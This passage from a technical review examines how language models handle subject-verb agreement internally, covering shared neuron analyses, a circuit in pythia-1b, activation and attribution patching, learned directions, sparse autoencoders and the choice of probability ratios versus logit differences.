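In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared a much wider range of grammatical patterns. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 English patterns, with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each. Their units are coordinates of the layers' outputs, like the neurons in the 2021 study. For each pattern, they selected the 1% of units whose activation at the last token differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

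On average, two different patterns of subject-verb agreement shared 40.3% of these units, while a subject-verb pattern and a pattern from another category shared 9.5%. Subject-verb patterns also overlapped with two other types of agreement, between a determiner and its noun ("these books") and between a pronoun and the noun it refers to ("the girls saw themselves"). The average overlap across these types was between 15% and 23%, while the overlap with patterns unrelated to agreement was 6% to 8%.

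A control experiment makes the shared units look less specific to grammar. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs in sentences to change the meaning while keeping the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped by 13.3% with the agreement units, not far below the overlap between different types of agreement.

Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on the pattern used to select them by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. This shows that the units matter for that pattern, at least in some models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as mainly correlational and call for more interventions on the shared units. The method also selects units that respond differently to correct and incorrect sentences, which need not be the units that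 determine the verb form.

### A circuit that works across constructions

Yao and colleagues tested directly whether the same components control agreement in different constructions. In the fully trained pythia-1b, they assembled a circuit, which is a small set of model components and their connections that accounts for most of a behaviour. Their circuit contains one attention head and 18 neurons. These neurons are units inside the feed-forward blocks, not coordinates of the layers' outputs.

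Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. They are strongly active for plural nouns and nearly silent for singular nouns and other words. The head, in layer 13, carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb. At that word, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 influence the verb. Three favour the correct form and five oppose it. Replacing the activations of those five with their averages increased the model's preference for the correct form by 24.7%. Mueller and colleagues had suggested that some components of other models also work against agreement.

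To measure how necessary the circuit is, Yao and colleagues replaced all its activations with their averages. In sentences with a prepositional phrase, the average log ratio between the right and wrong verb forms fell by 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76. To test whether the circuit is sufficient to control the verb, they inserted the activations from the same sentence with the other subject number. This moved the log ratio from 3.48 to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the −3.48 expected from a complete switch.

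They had found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, but it also worked in others:

| Sentence type | Example | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Subject next to verb | The guard | 67% | 78% |
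| Wikipedia text | The walls of the nave | 73% | 82% |

This is the best evidence that adjacent and long-distance agreement have much in common, at least in this model. The same few components control the verb in both cases. If the two mechanisms were completely separate, a circuit found in long-distance sentences should have had little effect on the verb after "The guard".

The overlap is not complete. Yao and colleagues also copied the circuit's activations between sentence types. Activations from long-distance sentences controlled the verb in adjacent ones at 85% to 93%, but the figure was only 53% to 59% in the other direction. They do not explain the difference. One possibility is that in "The guard", the number is already at the last word and can influence the verb without passing through the head. The head's activation would then contain less of what a long-distance sentence needs.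 If so, the model has a shared way of encoding number and choosing the verb, plus a step that moves the number to the last word and matters mainly when other words intervene.

When the researchers added an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the circuit's sufficiency fell to 42%, not enough to make the wrong form more likely. Adding adjectives or an opening phrase such as "At the office" made little difference. The 2021 distinction would not predict the adverb's effect, because that study grouped adverbs with prepositional phrases on the basis of their shared layer profile. The researchers suggest that the neurons in the last two layers may be specialised for predicting a verb directly after a noun phrase. If so, this part of the mechanism depends on the kind of word before the verb, whether or not that word is the subject.

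The circuit is also specific to one trained model. It leaves out a second head that carries number information more weakly. Yao and colleagues found that two other heads carried most of this information earlier in training, although the model's accuracy was already high. In ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model, the main head differed from run to run. The details of the circuit therefore may not hold for GPT-2.

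Kumon and Yanaka found further evidence that some components help mainly over longer distances. They studied sentences in which a word such as "who" belongs to a gap later on, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked". Three heads in layers 7 and 9 of Pythia 1B contributed to the prediction in all seven such constructions. For words such as "any", which usually need a negation or question, the important components varied between constructions. A model can therefore share a mechanism across one area of grammar but not another.

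When they amplified the three heads, subject-verb agreement improved only in sentences with a prepositional phrase or relative clause before the verb. They suggest that these heads help the model track sentence structure more generally. This would fit a shared agreement mechanism that needs extra support when the subject is far from the verb. However, sentences with the subject right next to the verb are also easier, so they may have left less room for improvement.

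## From single-neuron mediation to activation patching

### The same experiment under two names

When Yao and colleagues tested their circuit, they inserted activations from the sentence with the other subject number and measured how the verb changed. Researchers now usually call this activation patching. It means copying an internal activation from a run on one input into a run on another, to see how the output changes. Measuring a natural indirect effect is the same procedure: the experimenter stores a neuron's activation from a run on "The athletes", inserts it in a run on "The athlete", and compares the ratio $y$ with its value in an unchanged run. Later studies often score the result differently, but the runs and the replacement are the same. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the indirect effect as the result of a patch, and cite both Vig and colleagues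 and Finlayson and colleagues for it:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $m$ is any measure of the output, $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the original prompt, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the value that component $a$ has on the other prompt. The "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets. The other terms of mediation analysis have counterparts too:

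| Mediation analysis | Activation patching |
|---|---|
| original prompt | "clean" or "base" input, which receives the activation |
| prompt after swap-number | "patch" or "source" input, which supplies the activation |
| mediator | patched component |
| natural indirect effect | effect of the patch on the output |
| natural direct effect | effect of changing the prompt while patching the original activation back in |
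| zero intervention | zero ablation |

Finlayson and colleagues used the zero intervention only on attention heads, and it measures something different from a swap. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.0 after a singular subject and 5.2 after a plural one. The swap changes it by 0.2, the part that depends on number. Setting it to zero changes it by 5 and also removes everything else the neuron contributes. A component can therefore have a large effect when set to zero even if it carries no information about the subject's number. This is another reason for caution about head 0-10 in GPT-2 Small, which stood out only under the zero intervention. Marks and colleagues replace activations with their averages, which removes less of what the component always contributes.

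The 2021 study used the probability ratio, effect definitions and neuron-by-neuron procedure from Vig and colleagues. It added a task with a right answer and a set of controlled constructions. Comparing the top-ranked neurons across these constructions provided evidence about whether a model reuses its components.

Other groups were developing related methods. In 2020 and 2021, Geiger and colleagues used "interchange interventions", which also copy activations between inputs, to test whether a network's vectors correspond to variables in a proposed algorithm. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a factual statement and then restores single activations to find which ones recover the correct answer. The same year, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, to find a circuit of 26 attention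 heads in GPT-2 Small. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits by testing connections in turn and removing those with little effect.

The 2021 study's influence is easiest to trace through its test sentences, which Marks and colleagues adapted into sentence pairs for four constructions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) then used these pairs as a standard benchmark in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

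### The cost of testing every neuron

Patching each of GPT-2 Medium's 25,600 neurons separately on 300 prompts takes about 7.7 million runs for a single construction. Larger models have more neurons, and each run takes more compute. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 neurons in its feed-forward blocks alone, so patching those on the same number of prompts would take about 72 million runs.

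Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}} \, (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ is the rate at which the output measure changes as the activation increases. If $m$ rises by 0.3 per unit and the patch would raise the activation by 2 units, the estimated effect is 0.6. One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. Each sentence pair therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, or 900 passes for 300 pairs.

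The estimate is exact only if $m$ changes linearly between the two values. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most components of Pythia-70M, a small language model, but too low in the earliest layers. Attribution patching might therefore understate effects such as the layer 0 peak that Finlayson and colleagues found when other words separated subject and verb. To improve the estimate, Marks and colleagues used gradients from ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients.

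Relevance patching needs only one backward pass. It treats each non-linear step of the network as a fixed linear one while computing the gradient, which makes the result less noisy. *RelP* (2025) applies it to agreement in Pythia-70M, and Arora and colleagues found that it outperformed integrated gradients in almost all their tests on Llama 3.1 8B. But a gradient only predicts what a patch would do. Yao and colleagues used relevance patching to shortlist neurons, then intervened on them to check their effects.

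### Neurons that work together

Patching one neuron at a time can miss neurons that matter only in combination. Suppose two neurons carry the subject's number, and the verb changes only if both take their plural values. Each has an indirect effect of zero, although together they determine the verb. Mueller and colleagues also note in their 2024 survey that when researchers disable one attention head, others sometimes compensate.

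How much this matters depends on the component. In the gender-bias study, the individual effects of the attention heads added up to within about 11% of their joint effect, but the sum for neurons was far below their joint effect. Testing every combination of neurons is impossible, though. Even the 1,300-unit LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied has about 118 billion possible sets of four units. The 2022 follow-up ranked neurons by their individual effects and patched the top ones together, but such a ranking would not identify the two neurons in the example.

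De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, had the computer learn which units to change. They replaced the LSTM's state $h$ at the subject with

$$\hat{h} = (1 - m) \circ h + m \circ b$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 for the units to change and 0 for the rest, and $b$ contains their new values. Training adjusts both to make the verb form that the model had rejected more likely than the one it had preferred, while limiting the number of changed units. Because gradients cannot pass through a choice between 0 and 1, the mask can take values in between during training.

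On average, the method selected 5.7 of the 1,300 units and flipped 91.5% of the verb choices. Ranking units by integrated gradients and setting the top 26 to zero flipped only 31.5%. The search rarely selected units 776 and 988, the two that Lakretz and colleagues had found. When De Cao and colleagues changed the same units at every word instead of only at the subject, changing unit 776 and unit 79, which the earlier search had missed, was enough to flip 95.8% of the choices. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units selected at the subject start a memory that other units then hold. The result depends on the position of the intervention, as it probably did in GPT-2.

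This experiment shows that a few units can control the verb, but it does not quite measure an indirect effect, because the new values came from training rather than from a sentence with the other subject number. Many of these values were close to −1 or 1, the limits of what an LSTM unit can output. De Cao and colleagues write that the method would also work for transformers, but they tested it only on LSTMs.

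### Directions and features instead of neurons

A model may also represent grammatical number as a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared ways of finding such directions on 29 linguistic tasks, including agreement. Given a direction $a$ of length 1, they changed only the part of the original vector $f_b$ that lies along it, using the vector $f_s$ from the other sentence:

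$$f^* = f_b + (a \cdot f_s - a \cdot f_b)\, a$$

If $a$ is 1 for one neuron and 0 for all others, this is the single-neuron patch of the 2021 study.

The strongest method learned the direction that made the patch most effective. In pythia-1b, its average effect across layers and tasks was 10.74 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.66 for directions from a linear probe and 0.03 for random ones. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts then replaced the correct continuations with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". Patching along the learned directions could often produce these too. After subtracting the scores on this control, the learned directions scored 3.34 and the probe directions 4.24. A learned direction can thus have a large effect because it was trained to steer the output, even if the model does not normally use it.

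Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single direction for agreement in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. He looked for directions along which the last token's vector varies between prompts and to which the verb scores are sensitive. His measure of agreement is the probability that a model favours plural verbs more strongly after a plural prompt than after a singular one, so 0.5 is chance. When he kept only the selected direction in a late layer, this probability was 0.91 or higher in every model. It fell to 0.25 or less when he removed the direction, and to 0.10 or less when he reversed the direction. After "The key next to the cabinets", for example, reversing it reduced the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%.

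A strong effect is easier to obtain this close to the output. But the direction that the output matrix itself uses to separate singular from plural verbs failed the removal test, so the result isn't just a property of that matrix. Reversal also caused errors with other verbs in longer generated texts. The study supports the idea that models share a final step for agreement, but it does not show how information about grammatical number reaches the last token.

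A direction with a strong effect can be spread across thousands of neurons that each have a weak effect. Suppose changing the subject's number moves a vector by a distance $d$ along a unit direction $a$. The coordinate for neuron $k$ then changes by $a_k d$, and patching that neuron alone moves the vector only $a_k^2 d$ along $a$. If the direction is spread evenly over 1,024 neurons, each patch produces about 0.1% of the full movement. A ranking of single neurons would show many small effects but not the single direction they share.

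Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such directions without choosing a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a vector as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. On the sentences adapted from the 2021 study, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's preference for the correct verb form, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The autoencoders do not reproduce the vectors exactly, and Marks and colleagues counted each remaining error vector as a single unit, however many coordinates it had. They point out that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair.

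They also examined a circuit for agreement across a relative clause, which had two pathways. In the first, features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. The second also begins by detecting the subject's number, but then uses features that detect the start of a phrase or clause to move that information to the end of the clause. This circuit overlapped strongly with the one for prepositional phrases and less with those for adjacent subjects and verbs. That matches the division in the 2021 study, but the common first step suggests a shared mechanism with an added transport step rather than two separate mechanisms. The evidence is limited because this small circuit accounted for only 21% of the model's preference.

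Arora and colleagues question whether autoencoders are needed to find small circuits. A feed-forward block expands its input vector, applies a non-linear function to each coordinate and projects the result back to the original size. Using the coordinates before this projection as neurons gave circuits about 100 times smaller than using the block's outputs. With relevance patching, about 200 of these inner neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to preserve almost all the preference for the correct verb form, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. These circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features.

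Arora and colleagues suggest that the inner neurons work better because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. The neurons in the 2021 study lack this property because they are coordinates of the layers' outputs. Agreement may have looked more widely distributed in GPT-2 than it is, partly because the researchers chose these coordinates. Testing this would require measuring both kinds of neuron in the same GPT-2 model.

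### Probability ratios and logit differences

Most of these later studies measure the output with a difference in logits or log probabilities. For a single prompt, this contains the same information as the 2021 ratio. The softmax function divides both verb probabilities by the same number, which cancels in the ratio, so

$$\log y = \text{logit}_{\text{wrong}} - \text{logit}_{\text{right}}$$

For one prompt, the logarithm of $1 + \mathrm{NIE}$ is therefore the change in the logit difference, which is also the log odds-ratio that *CausalGym* uses. On this scale, a total effect of 1,000 is a change of 6.9, and a total effect of 5,000 is 8.5.

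The two measures differ once researchers average over prompts. The logarithm limits the influence of extreme prompts and treats proportional increases and decreases alike. Suppose a patch doubles $y$ on half of the prompts and halves it on the other half. The indirect effects are 1 and −0.5, which average to 0.25, so the neuron appears to support the correct form. On the logarithmic scale, the average is zero. The error is small for neurons with weak effects, but it raises the average for neurons whose effects vary, making them more likely to enter a selection of the top 5%.

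Logit differences also suit gradient methods better. If a patch changes the logit difference linearly by a total of 6.9, attribution patching estimates that change exactly. But it would estimate the relative change in the ratio as 6.9 when the true value is about 1,000, because the ratio grows exponentially with the logit difference. This is probably one reason logit differences became common as researchers moved from exhaustive patching to gradients.

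Neither measure shows whether the model still expects a verb. A patch that makes "is" and "are" each a hundred times less likely leaves the ratio and the logit difference unchanged, even though it has disrupted the prediction. Comparing the model's full output distributions before and after the intervention, as De Cao and colleagues did, can reveal this disruption.
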